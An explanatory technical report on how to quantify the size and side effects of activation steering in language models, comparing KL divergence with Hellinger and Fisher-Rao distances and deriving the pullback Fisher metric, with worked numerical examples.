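# Measuring the size and side effects of activation steering with Fisher-Rao and Hellinger distances

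## What is activation steering, and how is the size of an intervention usually stated?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs by modifying its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and answer, usually by adding a vector to them. The model's weights do not change, so steering needs no retraining and the user can switch it off at any moment. Researchers have used it to make models refuse more or fewer requests, flatter their users less, or answer in another language. However, the added vector usually changes other behaviours besides the intended one, and a large enough vector makes the model repeat itself or ignore the prompt.

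Anyone who steers a model therefore needs a way to state how large the intervention is and what else it changes besides its target. Two candidates are the Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances, which come from information geometry, a branch of mathematics that treats probability distributions as points in a space. What they might add depends on what people measure now, which depends on where in the model steering acts.

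### From a prompt to a next-token distribution

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms the result at each position separately. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream, written h.

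After the last layer the model rescales h to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, or logits, y, one per token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(y_i) / Σ_j exp(y_j)

These probabilities form the next-token distribution. The model draws a token from it, appends the token to the text and starts again.

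Steering intervenes partway up the stack. At a chosen layer, the residual stream becomes

h′ = h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the coefficient, sets its strength and sign. Layers add to the residual stream and do not overwrite it, so the term αv persists to the end, along with whatever the later layers do in response to it. The outcome is a new next-token distribution q in place of the old one, p.

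The most common way to compute v is as a difference of means. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, for example, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) generated 500 responses that show a trait such as joy and 500 that do not, averaged each set's activations at one layer, and subtracted one average from the other. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a widely used variant, takes the differences between matched pairs, which give opposite answers to the same question. Another method is to train a probe, a simple linear classifier that detects a concept from the activations, and steer along the direction it learns. Each method gives v a direction and a length, and the length depends on the data, the layer and the method.

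### Three quantities under one word

The size of an intervention can mean how far the activation moved, how far the output distribution moved, or how much the behaviour changed. The activation moves by ||h′ − h||, which equals |α| times ||v|| when steering simply adds αv to h. The change in behaviour is the change in a test result, such as the share of answers that agree with a mistaken user.

For the movement of the output distribution the standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

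KL(p||q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

Suppose that only three tokens can follow "The film was": "good", "fine" and "awful". The unsteered model gives them probabilities p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and steering towards gloom changes these to q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The forward KL divergence, KL(p||q), is then 0.6 ln 2 + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or 0.416 + 0 − 0.139 = 0.277. Exchanging p and q gives the reverse divergence, KL(q||p), which is 0.347. The forward divergence weights each token by its probability before steering, and the reverse by its probability afterwards. Both are zero when steering leaves the probabilities unchanged, and neither has an upper limit.

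### What the coefficient leaves out

Papers have mostly reported strength as a coefficient α in raw activation units. This makes results hard to compare, because the norm of the residual stream varies with depth and between models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that the norm grows with model size. The norm also depends on the number format. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, a Qwen model compressed to four bits had residual norms of about 430 at layer 10, against about 50 in uncompressed models. Coefficients of 40 to 60 in the compressed model were therefore equivalent to a coefficient of about 7 without compression.

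Some methods have no comparable coefficient. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that methods that rotate the activation use an angle instead, and others use an interpolation weight.

The common remedy is to divide by the length of the activation. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, defines the relative norm

ρ = ||h′ − h|| / ||h||

and Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses a close relative that divides by the average activation length at the layer. Srivastav's study steered the output language of seven models, with roughly 1 to 27 billion parameters, between English, Chinese and Spanish. Plots of ρ against layer and coefficient show that one value of α can stand for very different perturbations across layers and models. Many of the settings that worked had a modest ρ, and large values more often went with unstable or degenerate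 text.

The relative norm also allowed a fairer comparison of two methods for computing the steering vector. Vectors from CAA and from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the main axes of variation in a set of activations, can have very different raw lengths, so Srivastav compared them at similar ρ. In a small Qwen model, the PCA vector switched languages about twice as often as the CAA vector, in 24.5% versus 11.2% of cases from English to Chinese and 47.5% versus 25.2% from Chinese to English.

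Even a relative norm doesn't establish what counts as a large edit. In the model studied in *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), residual norms at the steered layers ranged from about 244 to 391, while the differences between emotional and neutral inputs had norms of 33 to 59. An edit with ρ = 1 would have been roughly seven times larger than any such difference in the data, so the study scaled its coefficient differently.

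### Why the length of the push is a poor guide

A steering vector's effect depends far more on its direction than on its length. Srivastav replaced the language vector with a random vector of the same norm. At layer 18 of the small Qwen model, the language vector produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for the random vector. Random vectors did affect some larger Qwen models, which drifted noticeably towards English. Raj ran a similar control on 109 steering settings across four models and seven behaviours. CAA vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.001 for random vectors of equal norm.

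The output distribution responds just as unevenly as behaviour does. *Features that Make a Difference*, a 2024 paper on dictionary learning, perturbed activations inside several models and found that the norm of the perturbation correlated only weakly with the resulting change in prediction loss. The effect of a perturbation varied by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction.

Even when the direction is fixed, the length of an intervention is a misleading measure of its effect, because the activation moves in proportion to α but the output does not. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model and tested the predictions on eleven real models. Near α = 0, the loss on ordinary text rises with the square of α, so small steps barely increase it. As α grows, the probability of most individual tokens rises to a peak and then falls, including many tokens that belong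 to the target concept. At very large α, the final rescaling leaves only the direction of v, so the model gives the same next-token distribution whatever the prompt, and doubling α again hardly changes the output.

Another complication is that adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of h. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the two. They rotated activations towards a concept by a set amount, then either kept the original length or stretched the result by up to a fifth. At the strongest rotation, stretching by a fifth gave the lowest perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) in every test, while the effect on the target barely changed. Stretching a rotated activation moves it further from its starting point, so the larger displacement did less damage in these tests.

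*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether a successful steering vector moves the activation to where the model would have put it without steering. Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a query. The examples had the right answers in the correct prompts, while the shuffled prompts matched the same answers to the wrong questions. The natural change is the distance between the model's activations on the correct and shuffled prompts, measured at the steered layer and the final token.

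The researchers then steered the model on shuffled prompts. They measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, and divided that by a reference gain. To get the reference gain, they copied in the final-token activations from the correct prompt at the steered layer and every later layer.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
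| Median natural change (norm) | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Steering vector (norm) | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Ratio of the two | 77 | 26 |
| Effect of the steering vector | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Effect of the same vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The vectors worked only at sizes far beyond anything that occurred naturally in the model at that point, and they had almost no effect at natural size. By this measure, the Qwen vector was three times further out than the Llama vector but had less effect, although the columns also differ in model, task and layer.

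In Llama, no control vector of the same norm had much of the intended effect. In Qwen, three did, with scores of 0.61 to 0.67, including one built for a different task, and a random direction scored 0.18. A steering vector with a very large norm can apparently produce the desired answer without being specific to it.

The ratios of 77 and 26 need careful interpretation. Shih and colleagues studied one task and one layer per model, and chose them because steering worked well there. The natural change may also be too small a baseline, which would inflate the ratios. When the researchers copied the correct-prompt activation into the steered layer alone, the effect was again close to zero, so the information the model uses for the task may be at other token positions or form in later layers. The ratios do show that a successful edit can lie very far from the model's ordinary activations. A relative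 norm would not reveal this, because it compares the edit with the length of h, not with how much h normally varies.

### The two usual answers, and a possible third

Lengths in activation space are a poor guide to how much the output changes, so researchers mostly measure side effects at the output. One measure is the KL divergence, KL(p||q), which *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) averages over a set of contexts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, use KL divergence to set the size of the intervention. Because vectors of equal norm can change the output by different amounts, they tune each vector's coefficient until the average divergence on neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11, and only then compare effects on behaviour. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, restrict the calculation to tokens outside the target concept,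 so that the intended change does not count as damage.

The other approach is to measure capability loss, which is how far a model's score falls on tests of general ability such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. Raj, for instance, looks for the strongest effect on behaviour that lowers the score on each of three such tests by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Researchers use similar tests in unlearning, where they try to remove chosen knowledge or abilities from a trained model and leave the rest intact.

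A capability test measures only the abilities it samples. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and because it has no upper bound, a few extreme prompts can dominate an average. The divergence can also be small even when the less likely tokens have changed rank, so *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) reports changes in their ranking as well.

The Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances also compare p with q, but they are symmetric and bounded, the Hellinger distance by 1 and the Fisher-Rao distance by π. These properties may make either distance a better measure of how far an intervention moves a model and how large its side effects are, or the distances may mostly restate KL on another scale. Whether the underlying geometry helps in choosing a good steering vector is a separate question.

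As a stricter control, Raj scaled random vectors until they caused about the same KL divergence as the CAA vectors on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. The random vectors still had almost no effect on that behaviour. Their average gain was at most 0.014 in any of the four models, against 0.081 to 0.168 for CAA. Two interventions can therefore shift the output equally far on unrelated prompts but have very different effects on the target behaviour, so even a well-chosen distance between distributions has to be reported with a measure of the target effect.

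## What do the Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances measure, and when do they disagree with KL?

Both distances are computed from the square roots of the probabilities, which gives changes in unlikely tokens more weight. Suppose one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0101 and another's rises from 0.50 to 0.51. Both gain 0.01, but the first token becomes about a hundred times more likely, while the second hardly changes. The square root of the first probability rises by 0.090, and the square root of the second rises by only 0.007.

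### From probabilities to points on a sphere

The probabilities p_i in a distribution add up to 1, so the point with coordinates √p_i lies on a sphere of radius 1. With three tokens this is an ordinary sphere, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 it is the equivalent in 100,000 dimensions. Square roots are never negative, so every distribution lies in the part of the sphere where all coordinates are zero or more.

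There are two natural ways to measure how far apart two points on a sphere are: straight through the inside, along the chord, or over the surface, along the arc. The squared length of the chord between √p and √q is

Σ_i (√p_i − √q_i)² = 1 + 1 − 2 Σ_i √(p_i q_i) = 2(1 − BC)

The sum BC = Σ_i √(p_i q_i) is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a measure of overlap. It equals 1 when p and q are identical and 0 when they have no token in common. The Hellinger distance is the chord divided by √2, which makes its largest possible value 1:

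d_H = √(1 − BC)

BC is also the cosine of the angle between the two points, seen from the centre of the sphere. The Fisher-Rao distance is twice that angle, or the length of the arc on a sphere of radius 2:

d_FR = 2 arccos(BC)

Distributions with no overlap are at right angles, so d_FR is at most π. Each distance determines the other through d_H = √2 sin(d_FR/4).

The radius of 2 comes from the Fisher metric, a rule for measuring very small changes to a distribution. If each probability p_i changes by a small amount ε_i, and the changes add up to zero, the squared length of the step is

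Σ_i ε_i² / p_i

A change of ε_i in p_i changes 2√p_i by about ε_i/√p_i, and the squares of these changes add up to the same sum, Σ ε_i²/p_i. The map from p_i to 2√p_i therefore preserves the Fisher length of every small step. *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance* (Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues, 2023) gives the full proof. The Fisher-Rao distance is the length of the shortest route from p to q, measured in Fisher length, an idea the paper traces to Harold Hotelling in 1930 and C. R. Rao in 1945. On a sphere, the shortest route is an arc of a great circle.

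Every point on the arc is a valid distribution. The chord cuts through the inside of the sphere, where the squares add up to less than 1, and is always shorter than the arc. For this reason, *Approximation and bounding techniques for the Fisher-Rao distances between parametric statistical models* (2024) uses the Hellinger distance as a lower bound on the Fisher-Rao distance.

In the earlier example, steering changed the probabilities of "good", "fine" and "awful" from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). BC is then 0.424 + 0.300 + 0.200 = 0.924, which gives d_H = 0.275 and d_FR = 0.783.

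Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared ten pairs of language models that tokenize text in the same way. The median chord between two models' next-token distributions for the same text ranged from 0.30 to 0.71 across pairs, which corresponds to a Hellinger distance of 0.21 to 0.50. An intervention with d_H = 0.275 at some position has therefore changed the prediction there about as much as switching to another model might.

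### How the distances relate to KL

For small changes, KL divergence and the two distances carry the same information. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026), a paper on training language models, expands each of them around the point where p and q agree. Both directions of KL begin with half the squared Fisher length, and the squared Hellinger distance begins with an eighth of it. It follows that

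KL(p||q) ≈ KL(q||p) ≈ d_FR²/2 ≈ 4 d_H²

Continuing the expansion by one term, with q_i = p_i + ε_i, shows where the measures begin to separate:

KL(p||q) ≈ ½ Σ ε_i²/p_i − ⅓ Σ ε_i³/p_i²

KL(q||p) ≈ ½ Σ ε_i²/p_i − ⅙ Σ ε_i³/p_i²

4 d_H² ≈ ½ Σ ε_i²/p_i − ¼ Σ ε_i³/p_i²

The third line is the average of the other two, and d_FR²/2 has the same two terms. A token that loses probability has a negative ε_i, which increases the forward divergence, KL(p||q), more than the reverse. This effect depends on the proportion lost, ε_i/p_i, so the formulas are accurate when every token keeps most of its probability and fail when some token loses almost all of it. In the film example, the forward and reverse divergences average 0.312, and 4 d_H² is 0.303.

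For changes of any size there are inequalities:

KL(p||q) ≥ −2 ln BC ≥ 2 d_H²

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, derive these from a family of divergences with a parameter called the order. The divergences never decrease as the order rises. KL has order 1 and −2 ln BC has order ½, so KL is at least as large. Since −2 ln BC does not depend on which distribution comes first, the bound applies to reverse KL as well. The remaining step, which *Bayesian fractional posteriors* (2016) gives in the same notation, uses the fact that −ln x is never less than 1 − x.

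A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small Hellinger distance. For instance, at the average divergence of about 0.1 used in *STEERCHECK*, the average d_H cannot exceed about 0.22. But KL can be arbitrarily large even when d_H is small.

The Hellinger distance does limit another quantity, the total variation distance (TV). TV is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It equals the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. Suresh (2020), in *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance*, proves that

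d_H² ≤ TV ≤ √2 d_H

If d_H is 0.05 at some position, the total probability of any group of tokens, such as names, swear words or the openings of refusals, has changed by at most 0.071 there.

### Conventions that differ between papers

Papers define the Hellinger distance differently, so comparing published values requires checking the formulas. Miyamoto and colleagues don't divide by √2, so their distance has a maximum of √2 instead of 1. van Erven and Harremoës don't either, and they define total variation without the factor of 1/2. The steering papers *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) and *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) both divide by √2. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* uses the squared distance, 1 − BC.

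The Bhattacharyya angle, arccos(BC), is half the Fisher-Rao distance. It differs from the Bhattacharyya distance that Oozeer and colleagues use, which is −ln BC and has no upper limit. *GSVD for Geometry-Grounded Dataset Comparison* (2026) gives the correct formula for d_FR, but its conversion from the Hellinger distance misprints an arccosine as a cosine.

Both distances depend on which tokens are counted as separate outcomes. Wurgaft and colleagues asked a model questions about days of the week and reduced its output to the seven day names plus a single class for everything else. Merging tokens can lower a distance but never raise it. If "good" and "fine" count as one outcome in the film example, d_H falls from 0.275 to 0.255. Distances over a few chosen tokens and a merged class are therefore lower bounds on the distance over the full vocabulary, and they miss any change within the merged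 class.

### What makes a distance principled

Papers on steering often recommend this geometry on principle. Oozeer and colleagues call the Hellinger distance between outputs, carried back to the activations (a pullback metric), a principled choice, and Picozzi describes the Fisher-Rao geometry of outputs as privileged. Words like "principled" and "privileged" can refer to several properties, which have different consequences for measuring steering.

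The Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances are symmetric, meaning the distance from p to q equals the distance from q to p. Researchers who use them don't have to choose between forward and reverse KL, but these distances don't distinguish losing a behaviour from gaining one.

The triangle inequality means that going from p to r directly is never longer than going through q. KL does not obey it. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, mild steering lowers "yes" to 0.25, and stronger steering lowers it to 0.05. The forward KL divergence is 0.144 for the first step and 0.225 for the second, but 0.830 for the two together, more than twice their sum. The Fisher-Rao distances are 0.524 and 0.596, and the total is their sum, 1.120, because all distributions over two outcomes lie on a single arc. With a true distance, adding the distances for two successive edits gives an upper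 limit on how far they moved the output together.

The upper limit on both distances matters most in averages over many prompts. Suppose steering produces a KL divergence of 0.01 on each of 999 prompts and 20 on one other. The average is about 0.03, and two-thirds of it comes from the single prompt. That prompt could add at most 0.001 to the average Hellinger distance.

However, the Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances reach their maximum once p and q no longer overlap, so they can't measure any further change. If a model was certain of "Paris", then d_H is 1 whether steering makes it certain of "Lyon" or of "banana". KL and total variation can't distinguish these cases either. Picozzi makes the related point that when steering moves probability between separate sets of tokens, describing that movement requires an additional measure of how far apart the tokens are.

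### How many samples it takes to notice the change

The Hellinger distance also has a practical interpretation. Suppose that someone sends the same prompt many times, records the first token of each answer, and tries to work out whether steering is switched on. For n independent answers, the overlap between the steered and unsteered cases is BC multiplied by itself n times:

BCⁿ = (1 − d_H²)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n d_H²)

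The overlap stays close to 1 while n is much smaller than 1/d_H² and then shrinks quickly. Suresh gives the established result that the best test needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/d_H² samples to decide between p and q with an error probability of δ. In the film example, 1/d_H² is about 13. If d_H were 0.01, it would be 10,000.

This rule applies when both kinds of error matter equally, or when both distributions are equally likely beforehand. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, show how it can fail otherwise. In their example, an outcome has probability ε under one distribution and never occurs under the other. The observer gives one distribution a small prior probability α and wants an overall error rate of α/10.

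The observer needs on the order of ln(1/α)/ε samples if the unlikely distribution is the one without the outcome, because only a long run of absences is strong enough evidence. If it is the one with the outcome, about 1/ε samples are enough, because seeing the outcome once rules out the other distribution. The Hellinger rule predicts the larger number in both cases. Steering that almost eliminates a rare token is similar, and a symmetric distance cannot show that the token's absence takes more samples to establish than its presence.

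The number of samples an observer needs to detect a change measures how easy the change is to detect. A harmless change of style may be obvious after five answers, while a dangerous change may take thousands to find.

### Chentsov's theorem

The most ambitious argument for this geometry is Nikolai Chentsov's uniqueness theorem. It relies on sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the data that keep everything useful for telling the distributions apart.

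Suppose the vocabulary has two versions of "good", with and without a leading space, and they occur in a ratio of 3 to 1 whether or not steering is on. Knowing which version appeared doesn't help you tell whether steering is on, so a record that lists both as "good" is a sufficient statistic. A sensible measure of change should give the same result whether or not the record distinguishes the two versions.

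The Fisher metric passes this test. In the film example, splitting "good" into two vocabulary entries turns its fall from 0.6 to 0.3 into two falls, from 0.45 to 0.225 and from 0.15 to 0.075, and BC is still 0.924. Ordinary squared distance between probabilities fails, because the same split lowers the contribution of "good" from 0.090 to 0.056.

Chentsov proved that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric on finite probability distributions that stays the same under all sufficient statistics. A Riemannian metric assigns lengths and angles to very small steps from each point. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) explains that the original theorem covers only finite sets of outcomes, which is enough for a next-token distribution. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) restates the condition as staying the same when outcomes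 are split in fixed proportions, as with the two versions of "good".

Dowty's own version concerns exponential families, in which each log-probability is a linear function of some parameters minus a normalising term. A transformer's softmax output has this form, with the rescaled final h as the parameter. If h can take any value, the result therefore applies to the distributions that a single model can produce. It assumes that the metric is unchanged by the family's standard sufficient statistics and grows in proportion to the number of independent draws in the data.

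Picozzi sketches a proof of the original theorem. Relabelling the outcomes loses no information, so the metric has to treat all outcomes alike at the uniform distribution. The metric there can therefore only be a multiple of the ordinary squared length. Splitting outcomes then extends the result to other distributions.

If we split the first outcome of the distribution (2/3, 1/3) into equal halves, we get the uniform distribution over three outcomes, and a step of (ε, −ε) becomes (ε/2, ε/2, −ε). The new step has an ordinary squared length of 1.5ε², which the Fisher metric multiplies by 3 at this uniform distribution, giving 4.5ε². The formula Σ ε_i²/p_i gives the same value at (2/3, 1/3), since 1.5ε² + 3ε² = 4.5ε². The same method works for every distribution with rational probabilities, and the result extends to all others by continuity.

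### What the theorem leaves open

The first step in the proof of Chentsov's theorem assumes that relabelling tokens makes no difference. The Fisher metric therefore treats two equally likely tokens identically, even if one is a synonym for the expected word and the other begins instructions for making a poison. So the theorem does not show that the metric measures what people care about.

Someone who considers the second token more important could use a weighted rule such as Σ w_i ε_i²/p_i, where w_i is larger for more important tokens. Its results stay consistent when a token is split into versions that each inherit its weight, but they change when tokens swap labels. The theorem excludes this rule by assumption, so it isn't an argument against using it. Researchers already treat tokens unequally when they have a reason to. *FishBack*, for example, leaves out the target concept's tokens.

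The theorem determines a metric for very small steps, up to a scale factor, as Picozzi notes. It also leaves open how to measure large changes. One way is to add up the small steps along the shortest route, which gives the Fisher-Rao distance. KL agrees with the same metric for small steps but differs from the Fisher-Rao distance for large ones.

An f-divergence between two distributions is the average, under one of them, of a function f of the ratio of their probabilities. *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) notes that all f-divergences are proportional to one another for small changes, provided that f is smooth at a ratio of 1 and curves upwards there. Both directions of KL and the squared Hellinger distance meet these conditions. Chentsov's theorem is therefore a reason to prefer the Fisher metric to Euclidean distance between activations or probability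 vectors, but not a reason to prefer the Hellinger or Fisher-Rao distance to KL.

### Two interventions that the measures rank differently

Suppose that four tokens can come next, with probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01). Intervention A moves 0.10 of probability from the most likely token to the second, giving (0.60, 0.30, 0.09, 0.01). Intervention B divides the least likely token's probability by 1,000 and adds the difference to the most likely token, giving (0.70999, 0.20, 0.09, 0.00001).

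| | A | B | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(p‖q) | 0.027 | 0.059 | B |
| Reverse KL, KL(q‖p) | 0.029 | 0.010 | A |
| Hellinger distance, d_H | 0.084 | 0.069 | A |
| Fisher-Rao distance, d_FR | 0.236 | 0.194 | A |

B is more than twice as large as A by forward KL, but smaller by the other three measures. The disagreement comes almost entirely from the fourth token, which contributes 0.01 × ln 1000 = 0.069 to the forward divergence of B. The increase in the most likely token's probability subtracts 0.010. Each further tenfold reduction in the fourth token's probability would add 0.023, without limit. B's forward KL exceeds A's once the fourth token has become about 40 times rarer.

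The Hellinger distance barely changes with these further reductions. If the fourth token's probability fell to zero, d_H would rise only from 0.069 to 0.071. More generally, if steering removes a group of tokens with total probability r and scales up the rest to fill the gap, BC is √(1 − r), so d_H is about √(r/2) when r is small. The reverse divergence is −ln(1 − r), or roughly r, and the forward divergence is infinite.

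Forward and reverse KL swap values when the change is reversed and a rare token becomes common. Suppose a model starts from the distribution that B produced and steering restores the original, so that the fourth token's probability rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Forward KL is now only 0.010, and reverse KL is 0.059. The Hellinger distance is 0.069 in either direction.

Forward and reverse KL are sensitive to different side effects. Forward KL measures how badly the steered model would predict text written by the unsteered one, so it responds strongly when steering suppresses something the model used to do. Reverse KL measures how badly the unsteered model would predict the steered model's text, so it responds strongly when steering introduces something new. Researchers usually report only forward KL, which is a weak measure of new behaviour. For example, a harmful response that was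 almost impossible before steering and occurs once in a hundred answers afterwards would barely increase it.

### When the loss of a rare token should count

Whether B should rank above A, as it does under forward KL, depends on how people use the model. If the model always chooses its most likely token, neither intervention changes the output at this position. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling. If this cut-off already excludes the fourth token, its disappearance makes no difference, and users could notice only A.

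With ordinary sampling, the importance of this change depends on how many answers are sampled. Out of a million answers to this prompt, about 10,000 would begin with the fourth token before B, and about 10 after it. The loss is serious if that token opens a warning about a drug interaction or an unusual but correct approach to a problem.

The loss is clearest when someone samples repeatedly and keeps the best answer. The chance of seeing the fourth token at least once in 100 attempts falls from 63% to 0.1%. Under A, every previously available answer is still easy to find. Forward KL is the better guide here because what matters is whether an answer can still be found, not how often it occurs.

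In other cases the rare token is an error, such as a misspelling or a word in the wrong language. Removing it may be an improvement, but forward KL counts the removal the same way. No measure in the table accounts for which token disappeared.

A very unlikely token can become much rarer and still add little to forward KL. A token that becomes k times rarer contributes p_i ln k, so one that falls from a probability of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹¹ adds less than 10⁻⁷. Forward KL becomes large when tokens with appreciable probability nearly vanish, or when a great many rare tokens do.

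Reporting forward KL and the Hellinger distance together makes such cases easy to spot. For small proportional changes, KL(p||q) is close to 4 d_H², so the ratio KL(p||q) / (4 d_H²) should be close to 1. It is 0.96 for A and 3.1 for B. A ratio well above 1 suggests that steering has almost eliminated some tokens, which a researcher can then identify. The ratio misses tokens that have newly become likely, but a researcher can check for those by using reverse KL in the same ratio.

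### Other bounded measures

Researchers who want a bounded measure have at least two other options. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p||m) + ½ KL(q||m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693, because m gives each token at least half the probability that either distribution gives it. *Topological Data Analysis in Information Space* (2019) notes that the square root of the divergence satisfies the triangle inequality, and uses this to bound the divergence by the squared Fisher-Rao distance. With d_FR defined as above, the bound is JS ≤ d_FR²/8, and the two sides are nearly equal for small changes. The divergence is 0.0070 for A and 0.0034 for B, so it also ranks A as larger.

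Total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. It is 0.100 for A and 0.010 for B, a much wider gap than the other bounded measures give, because it depends only on how much probability moved, not on how likely the token was to begin with.

This makes total variation a poor guide to how easily someone could detect a change. Suresh discusses a classical test whose guarantee is based on total variation and requires on the order of 1/TV² samples. For B that would be about 10,000, while 1/d_H² is about 212. The Hellinger distance is better for measuring detectability, and total variation is better for limiting how often the model's choice of token changes.

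### Choosing between Hellinger and Fisher-Rao

The Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances both depend only on BC and grow as it falls. They therefore always rank changes from the same distribution in the same order, and any analysis that uses only this order gives the same result with either distance.

Picozzi relies on this when comparing models. For each model, he computed the Fisher-Rao distance between its predictions for every pair of texts in a set, then measured how similarly different models ranked those pairs. He analysed the stability of the rankings using the BC values directly, since they determine the order.

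The Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances can rank interventions differently only when they are added up or averaged over prompts. For example, suppose one intervention has Fisher-Rao distances of 3.0 and 0 on two prompts, and another has 1.5 and 1.45. The first has the larger average Fisher-Rao distance (1.50 against 1.48) but the smaller average Hellinger distance (0.48 against 0.51). The Hellinger distance levels off as the overlap between the distributions disappears, so it gives less weight to the one extreme prompt.

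If the arc between two distributions is divided into many small steps, the Hellinger distances of those steps add up to as much as 11% more than the Hellinger distance between the arc's ends, whereas the Fisher-Rao distances add up to exactly the Fisher-Rao distance between the ends.

When multiplied by 2√2 so that the two agree for small changes, the Hellinger distance is always at least 90% of the Fisher-Rao distance. Averages over the same prompts can therefore rank two interventions differently only if their average Fisher-Rao distances are within about 11% of each other. Choosing between these two distances matters much less than choosing between either of them and forward KL, which more than doubled B relative to A in the example and has no upper limit as the fourth token's probability approaches zero.

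## Can the size of an intervention be predicted before it is made?

KL divergence and the Hellinger and Fisher-Rao distances all compare p with q, so a researcher has to run the steered model before computing any of them. But for small interventions, a single quadratic formula approximates all three using only the unsteered model and its derivatives. The formula also explains why vectors of equal length can have such different effects.

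### From KL divergence to the pullback metric

The derivation starts at the last layer. Let z be the vector that the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix, and let w_i be that matrix's row for token i. The token's logit is w_i · z, so the softmax formula becomes

ln p_i = w_i · z − A(z), where A(z) = ln Σ_j exp(w_j · z)

The function A, the log-normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to 1. If steering moves z to z + dz, then

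ln(p_i / q_i) = A(z + dz) − A(z) − w_i · dz

Averaging this over the tokens, with weights p_i, gives the KL divergence:

KL(p||q) = A(z + dz) − A(z) − w̄ · dz

Here w̄ = Σ_i p_i w_i is the average unembedding vector. It is also the gradient of A at z, so the KL divergence is the height of A at the new point above its tangent plane at the old point. This gap is a Bregman divergence, which *Bregman geometry in regular exponential families* (2026) defines for convex functions in general. *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) describes it as a non-Euclidean version of squared distance. If A(z) were ½|z|², the gap would be exactly ½|dz|², and the length of a step would determine its effect.

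The real A curves much more in some directions than in others. For a small step the gap depends only on this curvature, the matrix of second derivatives of A, which is the output Fisher matrix:

F = Σ_i p_i (w_i − w̄)(w_i − w̄)ᵀ

KL(p||q) ≈ ½ dzᵀ F dz

F is the covariance of the unembedding vectors when tokens are drawn from p. The step dz changes the logit of token i by w_i · dz, and dzᵀ F dz is the variance of those changes under p. If a step raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities don't change.

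*The Information Geometry of Softmax* works with this geometry at the last layer, but steering usually acts many layers earlier. Wang and colleagues carry it back to the steered layer with the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to h. Each column of J shows how z responds to a small change in one entry of h, so a step dh at the steered layer moves z by about J dh. Substituting this for dz gives

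KL(p||q) ≈ ½ dhᵀ G dh, where G = Jᵀ F J

G is the pullback metric. The layers in between are not linear, so J dh is slightly wrong, but the error affects KL only in terms of third order and above. Since KL ≈ d_FR²/2 ≈ 4 d_H² for small changes, the same matrix also predicts the two distances:

d_FR ≈ √(dhᵀ G dh)

d_H ≈ √(dhᵀ G dh / 8)

G is different for every prompt, token position and layer. In this form, it describes how changing the activation at one position affects the next-token distribution at that position. Predicting the effect of steering every position at once requires the derivatives with respect to all of those activations.

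### A case with two coordinates

Suppose activations have only two coordinates and G = diag(4, 0.01). The step (0.1, 0) has a predicted KL divergence of ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02. The step (0, 1) has ten times the Euclidean length, but its predicted KL divergence is only ½ × 0.01 × 1² = 0.005. Their Fisher-Rao lengths are 0.2 and 0.1.

A step along the second coordinate would need a length of 2 to reach a KL divergence of 0.02. The steps that produce this divergence therefore form an ellipse twenty times as long as it is wide, whereas steps of equal Euclidean length form a circle.

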